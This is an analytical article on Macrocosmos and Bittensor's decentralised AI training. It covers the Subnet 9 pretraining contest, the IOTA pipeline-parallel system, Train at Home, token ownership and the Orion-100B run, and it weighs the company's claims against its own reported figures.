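# Macrocosmos and its case for open, decentralized AI against centralized frontier labs

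## Bittensor, the founding of Macrocosmos and its first argument in 2024

Macrocosmos is an AI company that runs projects on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own cryptocurrency, TAO, for AI-related work. Will Squires and Steffen Cruz founded the company in March 2024. They aim to show that an open network that pays strangers for useful work can build models to rival those of frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable AI. Their first large attempt was a public contest in training language models, and in August 2024 they published a white paper explaining the reasoning behind it. Most accounts of Macrocosmos come from the company or from people with a stake in TAO.

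### Pretraining and who can afford it

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, to predict what comes next in a text. The weights start out random. In pretraining, the first and usually the most expensive stage, computers run the model over enormous amounts of text. The model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word), and the computers measure the error and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it. Later stages, such as fine-tuning, adapt the model to a particular use.

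Each round of adjustments to the model builds on the last, so the thousands of chips that share the work have to exchange results before the next round can start. Labs therefore keep the chips close together. Fortune (2025) described top AI as needing fleets of expensive computers in a warehouse, which leaves the race to firms with a lot of money. Macrocosmos' white paper, *LLM pretraining* (2024), reports that Meta used 1.46 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips to train the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, and 30.84 million hours for the 405-billion-parameter version. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the cost of GPT-4 at more than $100 million.

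Development costs were also rising. Macrocosmos' documentation page *Subnet 9* cited research that put the growth at 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, or roughly a tripling. The white paper forecast a much slower rise, to $500 million by 2030. If costs tripled every year, they would go from $100 million to $500 million in about seventeen months. The two estimates are inconsistent, but under either one, development would cost too much for a start-up or a university.

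### How Bittensor pays for work

Jacob Steeves, a former Google engineer, began work on Bittensor in 2015, and the network launched in 2021, according to Schwartz (2024) in *VCs are pouring hundreds of millions of dollars into Bittensor*. The network consists of subnets, each a separate market with its own task, such as collecting data or training models, and its own payment rules. Bittensor had 32 subnets in April 2024 and 128 by March 2026.

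A subnet's owner designs the task and writes the incentive mechanism, the rule that turns scores into payment. Miners, a name taken from Bitcoin, do the work, and validators check and score it. The network is permissionless, meaning anyone who follows the protocol can take part without approval.

*Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) describes Yuma Consensus, the procedure the network uses about every 72 minutes to combine validators' scores. Each validator's scores count in proportion to its stake, the TAO that it and its backers have locked up. The network finds the stake-weighted median, clips scores that stray from it, and pays miners in proportion to what remains. Validators earn more the closer their scores are to the consensus.

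Miners receive 41% of a subnet's new TAO, validators another 41% and the owner 18%, according to Maymin's *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026). In 2024 the network minted one TAO every twelve seconds, or 7,200 a day. A subnet that received 5% of that got 360 TAO a day, of which about 148 went to its miners, 148 to its validators and 65 to its owner. Until February 2025 the 64 largest validators decided how much each subnet received.

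The protocol can pay miners without any customers because it creates the TAO itself. Maymin, who co-owns a Bittensor project, compares the payments to seigniorage, the income from issuing a currency. The value of a miner's pay depends on the token's market price, which was high in April 2024. Schwartz reported that the venture firm Polychain held around $200 million of TAO, while some people on social media dismissed the token as a memecoin riding the hype around AI. Steeves replied that Bittensor was building a viable competitor to OpenAI and Google.

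### The founders and their purpose

Both founders came to Macrocosmos from the Opentensor Foundation, the organisation behind Bittensor, which Steeves co-founded. Cruz has a doctorate in physics from the University of British Columbia. He headed machine learning at Solid State AI, then became the Foundation's chief technology officer and built Bittensor's first subnet. Squires spent more than ten years at Atkins, an engineering group, where he led digital strategy and launched an AI accelerator of over 60 people. He then advised the Foundation on "Revolution", the upgrade that split Bittensor into many subnets. These details come from OAK Research's *Macrocosmos* (2025), a broadly favourable profile. Proof of Talk's *Will Squires*, a conference biography, adds that he worked on the British rail projects Crossrail and HS2.

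Macrocosmos traces its origin to Revolution, after which independent teams could run subnets. The Foundation was moving toward dissolution as the company took shape, according to TAO Daily's *Subnet Magazine Spotlights Brian McCrindle, Explores Macrocosmos and Bitstarter*. The founders had helped build the network whose token now rewarded their company's subnets, with 18% of those rewards going to the company as owner. By August 2024 Macrocosmos was running five subnets.

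Macrocosmos writes on its purpose page that "AI is too important to be captured and centralised." On the same page, it sets itself a narrower, technical mission of showing that open-source blockchains can produce models as good as the best. A reader could share either the conviction or the technical goal without the other.

The page does not explain why capture would be bad, but Steeves had given reasons elsewhere. In an interview for Fox Business' *Ex-Google employee launches open-sourced AI protocol to challenge tech giants*, he warned that closed funding rounds were creating an elite that would control AI, that such power can corrupt, and that federal licensing of AI developers would reserve the market for big corporations. He told Schwartz that the real danger was a world so centralised by AI that everyone else is in effect a slave to a few massive companies. Macrocosmos inherited this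 outlook but wrote mostly about cost and engineering. In May 2024, it added its own argument, on the *Pre-Training* page of its blog, that access to finished models is not enough and that the training process must become democratic too.

### The "third way"

Macrocosmos wrote the white paper with Taoverse, Datura and a contributor who signs as Const. They begin by asking how people will get access to generative AI at scale, who should build and govern language models, and what will keep the models improving. They argue that the answers depend on who owns the models and the training data.

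They describe two ownership structures. Under closed source, a company develops its models and data in private and gives the public access only through a website or API, so its strategic priorities shape every decision. Under open source, developers can freely use and build on the models and data, though the authors doubt how open the best-known examples, Llama and Mistral, are.

The next argument is about cost. According to the white paper, the computing needed for a state-of-the-art model doubles every ten months, and better chips and methods offset only part of that increase. As a result, only the very largest companies can pay for pretraining at the required scale. This applies to open models too. Llama is available because Meta paid for it and decided to release it, and Meta can choose not to release the next version.

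The authors propose Bittensor as a third way: a distributed network that pays people to improve open-source models quickly. It differs in its source of money and labour more than in who owns the models, since the contest produces open models that anyone can download. Newly minted tokens fund the work instead of a corporate budget, and it is done by whoever joins rather than by a company's staff. The argument therefore depends on token payments attracting enough computing power and skill, and the authors cite Bitcoin as a reason to think they can.

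### How far the Bitcoin analogy goes

The authors write that Bitcoin has become the world's largest supercomputer, on a scale no company, research body or government agency can match, and that it got there by rewarding contributors. Steeves had drawn the same lesson in 2015. The authors also chart the energy use of cryptocurrency mining alongside that of data centres, with projections to 2030, and conclude that mining is an excellent way to obtain the computing power future AI will need.

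Bitcoin shows that an open protocol can attract vast amounts of hardware with nobody in charge, but not that such hardware can train a model. A Bitcoin miner combines a bundle of transactions with a trial number, runs them through a fixed scrambling function called a hash, and repeats this with new numbers until the result falls below a target. No attempt depends on any other, so a million machines that never communicate search a million times as fast as one. Anybody can confirm a winning number almost instantly by running the same function on it. Most existing Bitcoin machines could not be switched to training, because their chips can only hash.

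Machines that train one model together must keep exchanging updates, and there is no quick way to prove that an update was computed honestly. In *A Dive into Bittensor's Decentralized Training Subnets*, a survey for the Bittensor validator Crucible Labs, Kassab and Bloomberg (2024) called coordination between miners paramount in this kind of work. Subnet 3, a different team's project, was then trying to train a 1.2-billion-parameter model this way. Its miners continuously streamed pieces of the model, which required a lot of communication. Its validators checked the miners' work by computing gradients (the directions in which to nudge the weights) themselves and comparing the results. Recomputing a gradient takes about as much computation as producing it did, so a validator who checked everything would have to repeat the whole job.

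The comparison with Bitcoin is also weak on pay. Bitcoin's rewards follow hashing power fairly closely. Lui and Sun examined data from all 64 Bittensor subnets up to February 2025 and found that miners' rewards correlated at 0.50 to 0.80 with their stake, but only at 0.10 to 0.30 with "trust", a measure of how validators rated their output. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake. Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another decentralised AI company, and some of the correlation with stake may arise because participants often stake what they have earned, as Maymin observes. Even so, these figures fit poorly with the idea of a network that simply pays for work done.

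In 2024 Macrocosmos did not have to solve the problem of splitting up training, because its contest left each model whole.

### The Subnet 9 contest

The contest on Subnet 9 began in November 2023, some months before the company existed. The white paper distinguishes the contest from decentralised training, in which many machines share one model. Kassab and Bloomberg likened it to a permanent competition on Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete for prizes.

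1. A miner trained a complete model within a size limit, on any data, and uploaded its weights to Hugging Face, a public website for AI models. The miner also recorded a digital fingerprint of the model on the blockchain, which settled who had submitted it.
2. Validators downloaded the models and drew a random sample from a huge public collection of web text, by August 2024 one called FineWeb-Edu. A fixed test would have invited miners to memorise it.
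3. Validators computed each model's perplexity on each batch of the sample. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability that a model gave to the token that actually came next. A score of 10 means, roughly, that the model was as unsure as someone choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower is better.
4. Validators compared every pair of models on every batch, counted wins, and turned each model's share of wins into a share of the reward.

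An older model had an advantage in these comparisons, because a newcomer won a batch only if its perplexity was at least 0.5% lower. If the older model scored 10.00, for example, a newcomer that scored 9.97 still lost, because it needed about 9.95. Without this margin, anyone could have downloaded the leading model, changed it trivially and collected the prize.

In the last step, the formula gave about 96% of the weight to the best model. With only two models competing, a lead of just over three percentage points in win rate was enough for that. Macrocosmos defended the winner-takes-all design by arguing that demand for AI concentrates on the leading models, so a few committed competitors were more valuable than many casual ones. It also expected less collusion, since only one model could win at a time.

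Miners could earn only from models they made public, whereas a closed lab makes money by keeping its weights private. Other miners could also take the leading model and train it further, which Macrocosmos called rebasing, so no one had to start from scratch.

The rule covered the weights but not the knowledge of how to produce them, and Kassab and Bloomberg noted that valuable insights often stayed with the winning miners. Publishing the weights also did not guarantee that others could build on them. The white paper describes models whose makers had rescaled certain weights to be extremely small or extremely large, so that the models still answered almost normally but further training stalled or wrecked them. The contest was also partly centralized, because Macrocosmos, as subnet owner, set the model sizes, the test data and the winning margin.

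### What the models achieved

The white paper reports perplexities for the best models from two contests, one at about 700 million parameters and one at about 7 billion. Of the three test sets, Wikitext-103 is a collection of Wikipedia text, and the other two come from the wider web.

| Model | Parameters | Wikitext-103 | Falcon RefinedWeb | FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt2-large | 774 million | 19.50 | 23.89 | 19.50 |
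| Subnet 9, 700M contest | 769 million | 15.89 | 15.57 | 15.21 |
| phi-2 | 2.8 billion | 9.79 | 15.19 | 12.09 |
| falcon-7b | 6.9 billion | 6.56 | 11.06 | 9.94 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.2 billion | 4.93 | 9.11 | 7.18 |
| Subnet 9, 7B contest | 6.9 billion | 7.08 | 13.65 | 8.59 |

The smaller model beat gpt2-large on all three sets, but OpenAI had released gpt2-large in 2019, and the authors describe it only as state of the art in its time. They also call the result close to that of phi-2, a Microsoft model almost four times the size. That holds on RefinedWeb, the text validators were using to score the contest, but on Wikitext-103 the Subnet 9 model was nearer to gpt2-large.

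The same pattern is clearer in the larger model. The paper concludes that this model matched falcon-7b, a state-backed model from Abu Dhabi, on every benchmark used, but its own table contradicts this. The Subnet 9 model's perplexity was 8% higher than falcon-7b's on Wikitext-103 and 23% higher on RefinedWeb. It was 14% lower on FineWeb-Edu, which was then used for scoring and which, according to the paper, most miners were likely to train on too. Falcon-7b had its own advantage on RefinedWeb, its main training text, so Wikitext-103, where the Subnet 9 model was behind, is probably the fairest comparison of the three. Mistral-7B, from 2023, beat the Subnet 9 model on every benchmark.

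The contest had produced working models of a respectable size from people no lab employed, but it had not reached the state of the art. By December 2024 it had six miners. Kassab and Bloomberg, who were sympathetic to the project, still saw a significant gap on popular benchmarks between the models such contests produced and leading models. They blamed much of the gap on neglect of fine-tuning and data selection.

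Macrocosmos estimated that miners had earned about $5 million in TAO over the life of the subnet. It contrasted this with the billions that technology giants spend and asked readers to compare the results with projects of equivalent size. The comparison is less favorable to Macrocosmos when made with a single model. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, the chip time for Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama comes to about $2.9 million. That excludes Meta's staff and failed experiments, while the $5 million covers several contests and measures miners' earnings, not their spending.

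The miners may have had better models than the ones they published. A miner in first place gained nothing by releasing a better model, so the most profitable plan was to keep stronger models in reserve and publish the next one only when a rival took the lead. The authors call this model hoarding and admit that it was a design flaw that rebasing alone could not fix. They had started a parallel contest with a margin of 0.1%, and they planned a margin that would shrink over time, making an old lead easier to overturn. A shrinking margin puts pressure on the leader but still does not reward early publication. Squires later told Kassab, in *An Interview with Will Squires from Macrocosmos*, that even the mature contest had fallen short of its goal of competing with centralised labs.

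## From rival models to shared training in 2025

In a November 2025 interview published by The TAO Daily, Squires told Sami Kassab that the Subnet 9 contest had produced some of the earliest decentralised models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters. Kassab runs what Fortune (2025) describes as a hedge fund dedicated to Bittensor, so neither man was neutral. Squires said the contest's design then "reached full maturity but fell short" of competing with centralised labs. He blamed an economic barrier to entry, other inefficiencies, and the scaling laws, the patterns by which models improve as their size, data and computing power grow.

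In June 2025, Macrocosmos relaunched Subnet 9, replacing the contest with IOTA (Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture), in which miners train parts of a single model together.

### Why the contest could not grow

Every entrant in the contest needed enough hardware to train a whole model, so each increase in model size shut out more miners. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, which covers the weights, the gradients and the running averages that the training algorithm keeps. A 14-billion-parameter model needs about 224 GB, which takes three of the 80 GB chips that data centres use.

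Entrants also duplicated one another's work. Macrocosmos conceded in *Why IOTA is different*, a comparison from June 2025, that each round kept only the best model and discarded the rest, even if a losing entry contained something new. If ten miners with equal machines each trained for a week, the network ended up with a model trained for one week on one machine. Adding miners increased the competition but not the computing power used to train any one model, which is probably what Squires meant about the scaling laws.

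Data parallelism, in which every participant trains a copy of the same model on different text, removes the duplication of effort. But each participant still has to hold the whole model in memory. For large models, that requires servers with eight H100 chips each, according to the company's technical primer, *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025). IOTA combines data parallelism with pipeline parallelism, which splits the model itself.

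### How IOTA trains one model

A language model is a stack of layers. Text enters at the bottom, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called activations, for the layer above. IOTA splits the stack into stages and gives each to a different group of miners.

1. A miner registers, and the orchestrator, Macrocosmos' central coordinating program, assigns it a stage. At the next full synchronisation the miner copies the current weights for that stage from the miners already working on it.
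2. In the forward pass, miners at the first stage read text from the dataset, run it through their layers and send the activations onward. Miners at the last stage compare the model's prediction with the real next token and calculate the loss, or error.
3. In the backward pass, gradients travel the other way. Each miner uses them to work out how to adjust its own layers, then sends gradients to the stage before.
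4. Several miners hold copies of each stage and see different text, so the copies drift apart. Once enough miners have completed a minimum number of batches, the orchestrator tells them to upload their weights, and the miners average them. It leaves out anyone below the minimum, so one slow laptop cannot hold up the rest.
5. A validator picks a miner at random, reruns part of its training and checks that the results nearly match. Miners do not know when a validator is watching.

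Averaging also works as a check on miners. The orchestrator cuts a stage's weights into as many pieces as there are pairs of miners, and the two miners in each pair average the same piece separately. If their results disagree, one of them has failed or cheated. With 50 miners there are 1,225 pieces, and the network loses a piece only if both miners responsible for it fail. If ten miners failed, it would lose 45 pieces, less than 4%.

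Slow internet connections were the hardest problem. Quinque and colleagues assumed ordinary speeds of 50 to 200 megabits per second, compared with 200 gigabits or more inside a data centre, and estimated that activations had to shrink by a factor of 100 to 300 to compensate. They redesigned some of the model's layers so that 32 numbers crossed each boundary instead of 2,048, and halved the storage for each number, for a total reduction of 128 times. A 1.5-billion-parameter model with three such boundaries learned almost as well as an unmodified one over 400 million tokens. Quinque and colleagues wanted to repeat the test on up to 100 billion tokens before relying on the result.

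Splitting the model reduces the memory each miner needs, because a miner holds only its own stage. By the same rule of thumb, a 15-billion-parameter model needs 240 GB, but a fifth of it needs 48 GB, which fits on one data-centre chip. Squires told Kassab that the hardware requirement was now low and independent of model size. That holds only if the number of stages grows with the model, and every added stage brings another internet link that can be slow or break.

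### Payment for checked work

The contest gave nearly all of the reward to one winner, whereas IOTA's first payment rule divided it among miners in proportion to their points. A miner earned one point for each backward pass that a validator checked and approved. Points kept their full value for a fixed time and then expired.

Suppose scores last ten hours, and a validator credits a miner with 120 passes at 09:00 and 80 more at 14:00. At 16:00 the miner has 200 points, and if all miners together have 4,000, it receives 5% of the miners' reward. The first 120 points expire just after 19:00, leaving 80, which earn 2% if the total is still 4,000. Those expire soon after midnight, so the miner then has no points unless it has kept working.

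Lengthening that period steadies a miner's income, since more checks count towards it, but also lets a miner that has begun to cheat keep earning. At launch, a validator could need up to an hour to reproduce one miner's work, according to Macrocosmos' *Subnet 9 Validating*. Random checks spared validators from repeating the entire training run but left most work unexamined at any given moment.

Macrocosmos later changed how miners are scored. Under the August 2026 rules in its *Scoring, Rewards & Kicking*, validators score forward passes instead of backward ones and add up roughly a day's scores. They apply several statistical tests, including one that checks whether a miner's activations agree with those of others on the same layer. Miners are still paid in proportion to their scores.

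### Less room to innovate

Because validators check miners' work by repeating it, a miner who discovered a better way to train would produce different numbers and fail the check. Quinque and colleagues acknowledge that, for now, miners cannot experiment with the training algorithm. In the contest, miners could use any data or method, because validators judged only the finished model. The 2024 argument for an open network relied on attracting skill as well as hardware, but IOTA's miners compete on speed, reliability and cost, which makes them suppliers of computing power more than researchers.

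Macrocosmos moved the search for ideas to Subnet 1, which it relaunched in December 2025 as a set of programming contests called Apex. Entrants in the first contest wrote code to compress matrices, and Macrocosmos promised in *Subnet 1 Incentive Mechanism* that the winning entry would directly improve Subnet 9. In a later contest, described in *Subnet 1 Apex*, entrants looked for a better way to route activations through a simulated network of 96 miners, some of them slow or liable to drop out. Entry cost $1, a newcomer had to beat the leader by 1%, and the code became public a day after evaluation.

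This brought outside ideas into IOTA. *Orion-100B*, Cruz's 2026 account of a much larger training run, credits Subnet 1's miners with helping to develop the run's routing method. But Macrocosmos chose the problem, kept the simulator's code proprietary and promised only to consider the best entries for IOTA. Someone with a new idea about training itself, such as a better rule for updating weights, still had no way to try it on the live model and get paid. Apex also kept the old contest's winner-takes-all prize, though the reward now shrinks the longer a leader goes unbeaten.

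### The failed launch

IOTA opened to the public in early June 2025, about two months after work on it began. The target was a 15-billion-parameter model in five stages, and anyone could join. Cruz writes that it "fell over almost immediately" from overload and adversarial attacks. Quinque and colleagues had designed a defence called CLASP but left it out of the first release. It would send text along random routes through the miners and look for those whose presence raised the loss. They had tried it only in a toy simulation of 25 miners.

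In July the company scaled back to a 1.5-billion-parameter model in three stages, a decision Cruz calls unglamorous and unpopular. Between August 2025 and April 2026 the team ran more than 700 controlled experiments at that size, processing almost 15 trillion tokens, and rebuilt every part of the code. The team wanted to make the system work, and nobody expected a useful model from it.

Macrocosmos's public statements in this period claimed much more than its results supported. On 26 June, weeks after the launch, the company wrote that IOTA had solved the accessibility problem and that anyone, anywhere could contribute to training a frontier model. Quinque and colleagues described a system capable of training at frontier scale, based on experiments with 1.5 billion parameters. In November Squires told Kassab that IOTA had become 20 times faster in a month and would become another 15 times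 faster within two weeks. Together those figures imply a 300-fold gain, while Cruz puts the improvement from August to April at roughly tenfold. The two men may have measured from different starting points, but Cruz gave his figure afterward, and it covers the whole period.

### Access: Train at Home

The clearest attempt to widen access was Train at Home, an app that uses an ordinary Mac for training on IOTA. Macrocosmos unveiled it in London in November 2025 with a waiting list and opened it to everyone on 10 February 2026, according to The TAO Daily's *Train at Home Is Now Open to Everyone*. Users install the app and press a button, and their Mac receives a share of the training work. They don't need an account or any knowledge of machine learning. The Mac must have an Apple chip and 16 GB of memory. Linux support was still to come.

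According to its *TAH User Guide*, Macrocosmos pays users about once a day in alpha, the subnet's own token, if they have supplied a wallet address and earned at least about 0.4 alpha. The company can freeze payouts for any period in which the shared model's loss fails to reach a new low, so participants can do everything correctly and still go temporarily unpaid. A fast machine can also sit idle while it waits for slower ones to send back gradients.

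The TAO Daily's *How IOTA is Turning People's MacBooks Into a Global AI Training Swarm* reports that 815 participants trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 4.5 billion tokens in a 13-day run completed by late February 2026, reaching a lowest loss of 4.719. By comparison, the old contest had six miners in December 2024.

They did not train the model very far. Its loss of 4.719 corresponds to a perplexity of about 112, while the best 700-million-parameter model of the 2024 contest scored between 15 and 16. The models were tested on different texts, so the comparison is rough, but that could not explain such a wide gap. Much of the gap comes from the short run, since a common guideline is about 20 training tokens per parameter, or 30 billion for a model of this size. The run also used little computation. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, a single H100 working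 at 40% of its peak speed could have done the same training in a little over a day.

Consumer laptops on home connections trained one model together, which many researchers had thought impractical, but this did not give their owners a part in building a competitive model. Cruz calls Train at Home a demonstration, and he still lists permissionless participation and consumer machines as future steps in his plans for larger models. Squires told Kassab that IOTA's miners included not only AI engineers working in their spare time but also professional mining teams with links to large data-centre providers.

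### Openness: weights that nobody can reconstruct

In 2024 a miner could earn only from a model it had published, so the payment rule produced open weights. IOTA pays miners for verified passes whether or not anyone releases the finished model. Publication became a separate decision from payment, and in the November interview Squires described a business that would often not release its models.

He wanted to sell training capacity. The network might build its own models, or Macrocosmos might lease it to organisations that wanted to train theirs. Squires told Kassab that privacy was critical for enterprise customers, so the company was working to make the weights "inherently inconstructible", meaning that the hundreds of strangers training a model could not piece it together from the parts they handled.

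Splitting a model does not achieve this by itself. In the 2025 design, miners at the same stage copied weights from one another, and the network recorded its data in a globally accessible database. Someone who ran one miner at each of three stages could have collected the whole model. Squires was describing a feature that was still being researched and that customers could not yet buy.

The change is reasonable in that paying customers would make the network less dependent on newly created tokens, and a small company that trained a private model cheaply would still compete with the frontier labs. It also fits Macrocosmos' May 2024 argument that the training process should become democratic, but it fits poorly with the "third way" promised in the white paper, a network that paid people to improve open-source models. A leased network would leave the public dependent on its customers' decisions,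 much as Llama's users depend on Meta's.

### Ownership: the model, the token and the decisions

At the London launch, Macrocosmos offered contributors a "shared ownership model" that would give them a share of the value created by the model they helped to train, according to The TAO Daily's *Training at Home Launch*. Miners receive tokens, but ownership could also mean rights over the model or a say in how the project is run.

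Rights over the model would let a miner use it, sell access to it or decide whether to publish it. Each IOTA miner holds one stage while working and receives only alpha as a reward. A customer that leased the network to train a private model would want those rights for itself.

In February 2025, Bittensor gave each subnet its own token, called alpha. According to Bankless, a crypto news outlet, miners earn alpha and can keep it or exchange it for TAO, and alpha's market price helped determine how much new TAO the subnet received. A miner who keeps alpha therefore has a financial interest in the subnet's success but no claim on a particular model's income, and profits from a successful model only if it increases demand for the token.

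One company receives the owner's 18% of new alpha, while all the miners share 41%. If the 815 Train at Home participants had split the miners' portion equally, each would have received about 0.05% of new alpha.

In *On owner alpha, and funding the fire* (June 2025), Squires defended the owner's share as one of Bittensor's "superpowers" because it had paid for teams like his. But selling alpha on the open market could lower the price for every other holder, and he reported that subnet teams had stopped hiring and were worried about payroll. Macrocosmos had sold none of its alpha for four months and turned instead to private deals with investors such as DSV, a fund that backs Bittensor. Private sales avoid an immediate fall in the price, though the buyers may sell later.

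In the same post he wrote that the company should consider itself "servants to holders, and mere shared owners of the technologies". Holders are people who own the token, including investors who have never trained anything but not a miner who sells each day's pay to cover the electricity bill. He offered holders regular news and asked for their feedback, but did not offer them a vote. They can also sell their tokens, which may reduce the subnet's income but gives them no say in decisions.

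Most decisions pass through the orchestrator. Quinque and colleagues chose a central hub over a fully peer-to-peer network because a hub could monitor every interaction, which they considered critical for enforcing payment, auditing behaviour and protecting the system. Strangers attacked the network almost as soon as it opened in June, which supports that choice. Later versions let miners send activations directly to one another, but assignments and discipline remained centralized. Under the 2026 rules, those in charge of a run can raise or lower an individual miner's earnings using a multiplier, remove a miner at any time, or ban a person and all of their machines.

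With the hub, agreement among validators also no longer provides independent evidence that their scores are correct. Bittensor rewards validators for matching the consensus, on the assumption that independent judges who agree are probably right. On Subnet 9, however, validators send their spot checks to the orchestrator, which pools them and returns one set of scores for all to submit. Macrocosmos presented the resulting agreement as an advantage, and pooling does spare validators from duplicating slow checks.

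By 2026 Macrocosmos was also renting chips itself for some runs. Its *Auditor Payout System* lets anyone look up which machines the company chose, what it paid and which alternatives it rejected, if it turned on auditing when it created the run. Outsiders can use those records to criticise a purchase, but Macrocosmos still chooses the machines.

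## The economic case of 2026 and the 100-billion-parameter test

In its 2024 white paper, Macrocosmos asked who should build and govern language models, but by the spring of 2026 it was talking mainly about the cost of training them. Its founders argued that giant data centres were becoming unaffordable, and that IOTA could train large models for a fraction of the price on otherwise idle chips. Their main evidence was Orion-100B, a short training run of a 100-billion-parameter model, about 67 times the size of the models IOTA had trained the previous winter.

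### The argument about data centres

Cruz made the economic case for decentralized AI in an interview with the journalist Craig Smith, published on 29 April 2026. According to the podcast's episode notes (Eye on A.I., 2026), he argued that projects such as Stargate and Colossus cost tens of billions of dollars, and that the economics stop making sense as developers want ever larger models. TAO Daily's *Eyes on AI* reports that he compared these projects to the Large Hadron Collider, because eventually only a government can afford to pursue the next research question. He expected mainstream opinion to shift towards distributed training by 2028.

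Cruz proposed using cheap computing power wherever it was available. If Iceland had surplus electricity for 12 hours, IOTA could send work there during that time. He aimed to train 70-billion-parameter models at 10% to 20% of the cost of centralised training. The intended customers were law firms, hospitals and start-ups that wanted their own models but could not afford them, according to Eye on A.I.'s *Training AI Models Without a Billion-Dollar Data Center* (2026). Serving these customers keeps part of the older argument about fairness, but a hospital that buys cheap training gets only a model, and neither it nor the miners get a say in how the network runs.

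The largest firms were still building computing clusters in the autumn. Meta engineers Lee, Bayani and colleagues (2026) write in *Inside Prometheus* that the first phase of a gigawatt-scale cluster made the company's Muse models possible. Cruz's forecast was for 2028, so Prometheus does not refute it. In 2026, however, high costs kept small developers out more than they stopped large ones.

### Training in the idle hours

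In June, Macrocosmos' *The Case for Liquid Training* explained that the cheap chips would come from idle inference capacity. Demand for inference, or running finished models for users, rises and falls, so owners keep enough chips for the busiest hours and leave some idle the rest of the time. Training cannot easily fill those gaps because it normally ties up many neighbouring chips for long periods.

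Macrocosmos wants to make training "liquid", so that it uses idle computing capacity and gives way when users return. According to TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos Makes the Case for Liquid Training Over Bigger GPU Clusters*, this requires a training job to pause and resume without losing progress, run on chips of different makes and ages, and cope with poor connections.

In the post's example, an owner raises the productive use of a fleet from 60% to 85%. If the fleet has 100 chips that each cost $1 an hour whether or not anyone uses them, it costs $2,400 a day. At 60% use, the chips do 1,440 useful hours of work a day, at about $1.67 an hour. At 85%, they do 2,040 hours, at about $1.18. The fixed cost of a useful hour falls by 29%, which Macrocosmos rounds to 30%.

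That saving goes to the owner, and a training customer benefits only if the owner passes some of it on. The owner has room to offer a large discount because the main extra cost of using an idle chip is electricity. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, which costs about 7 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with a rental price of around $2 an hour.

The size of the discount on idle computing hours depends on demand from other buyers. Macrocosmos points out that Amazon already sells spare capacity at "spot" prices and that OpenAI's Batch API also helps keep chips busy. The argument is also in tension with Squires's statement to Kassab that computing power would stay scarce throughout the 2020s, since scarcity would tend to raise the price of idle hours too.

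### What happened in the Orion run

In October 2025, the founders defended decentralised training at a debate in San Francisco. Cruz recalls that a leading researcher on the other side compared distributed pretraining to "fighting gravity" and left soon afterwards. Macrocosmos aimed to show with Orion-100B that pipeline parallelism could work at a size the sceptics thought impractical.

The company divided the model's 90 blocks of layers into 16 stages and ran three copies of the whole pipeline. Each stage of each copy ran on one Nvidia A100 chip, for a total of 48. Macrocosmos obtained the chips from several providers and linked them over the internet. The chips were in five data centres, all in the United States, although Cruz's abstract calls the infrastructure globally distributed. The median upload speed was 856 megabits per second, at least four times what IOTA's designers had assumed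 for ordinary connections in 2025.

Even at that speed, sending uncompressed activations between stages would have caused long delays. Each transfer would have been 140.6 MB and taken about 1.3 seconds to upload. Macrocosmos compressed it 64-fold to 2.2 MB, which takes about 0.02 seconds. A batch crosses 15 stage boundaries going forward and 15 going back, so compression cut its total upload time from about 39 seconds to 0.6. The system also sent data while the chips were computing, which reduced the remaining delay.

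Large models suit this method better than small ones. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a review by Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, explains that doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the data they must send but quadruples the computation. The chips therefore spend a smaller share of their time waiting for the network.

In each cycle of the run, every replica took about ten training steps on its own, which lasted 100 minutes on average. The machines then spent about 22 minutes synchronising their weights.

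The chips trained the model at an average of 30.8% of their theoretical peak speed, reaching 38% over the best six hours, when no machines joined or left. Cruz equates these figures to 65% and 82% of the speed the same chips would reach in one place with fast links. The comparison appears to leave out pauses for synchronisation, which took up 18% of the time. Including them lowers the 65% figure to about 53%, assuming chips in one place would lose almost no time to synchronising.

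Cruz expects that taking 100 steps between synchronisations will shrink the pauses to about 2% of the time, with no loss of quality. Earlier research supports longer intervals, though Epoch AI reports a small loss of performance and warns that it grows with the number of replicas. Orion had only three replicas, whereas going from one to eight lowers performance about as much as losing a third of the computing power.

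Cruz describes the run as a "system-viability proof". Strangers could not join it, and it used no consumer machines. He lists four later steps: a mixture of chips, cheap rentals that the provider can take back at short notice, untrusted participants, and finally home computers. Orion therefore tested how well liquid training tolerates internet links, and the run continued when some machines were slow to upload. It did not test a mixed fleet or a job that repeatedly gives up its chips to paying users.

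### How much training it completed

Orion processed 1.1 billion tokens in about two days before Macrocosmos stopped the run to save money. That is 0.055% of the 2 trillion tokens a model with 100 billion parameters needs under the older guideline of 20 tokens per parameter. Developers now often train for much longer than that guideline suggests.

The system processed about 9,000 tokens a second while training. At that speed, the same 48 chips would need about seven years to process 2 trillion tokens. Over the whole two days, the system processed 1.1 billion tokens, so it averaged about 6,400 a second. At that rate, the job would take ten years.

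Macrocosmos could finish in 100 days at the faster rate by using about 1,240 A100s, assuming that extra replicas caused no loss of efficiency. The bill would stay roughly the same, because more chips would work for less time. At Cruz's lowest price of $1.25 per chip-hour, the 48 chips cost $60 an hour, so the two-day run cost about $2,900 in rent. The full 2 trillion tokens would cost between $3.7 million and $5.2 million.

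These sums are modest for a model of this size, but they are projected from only two days of training. Orion's replicas stayed consistent with one another and the model learned stably over that period, which was an engineering achievement. A prospective customer still cannot judge from this how good the finished model would be or whether the system would stay reliable for months.

### Whether it was cheaper

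Cruz compares Orion with Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that Covenant AI trained using data parallelism. Each participant therefore needed a server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. He says such a server rents for about $50 an hour, compared with $20 for an Orion replica, and calls this a 2.5-fold reduction in the cost of entry.

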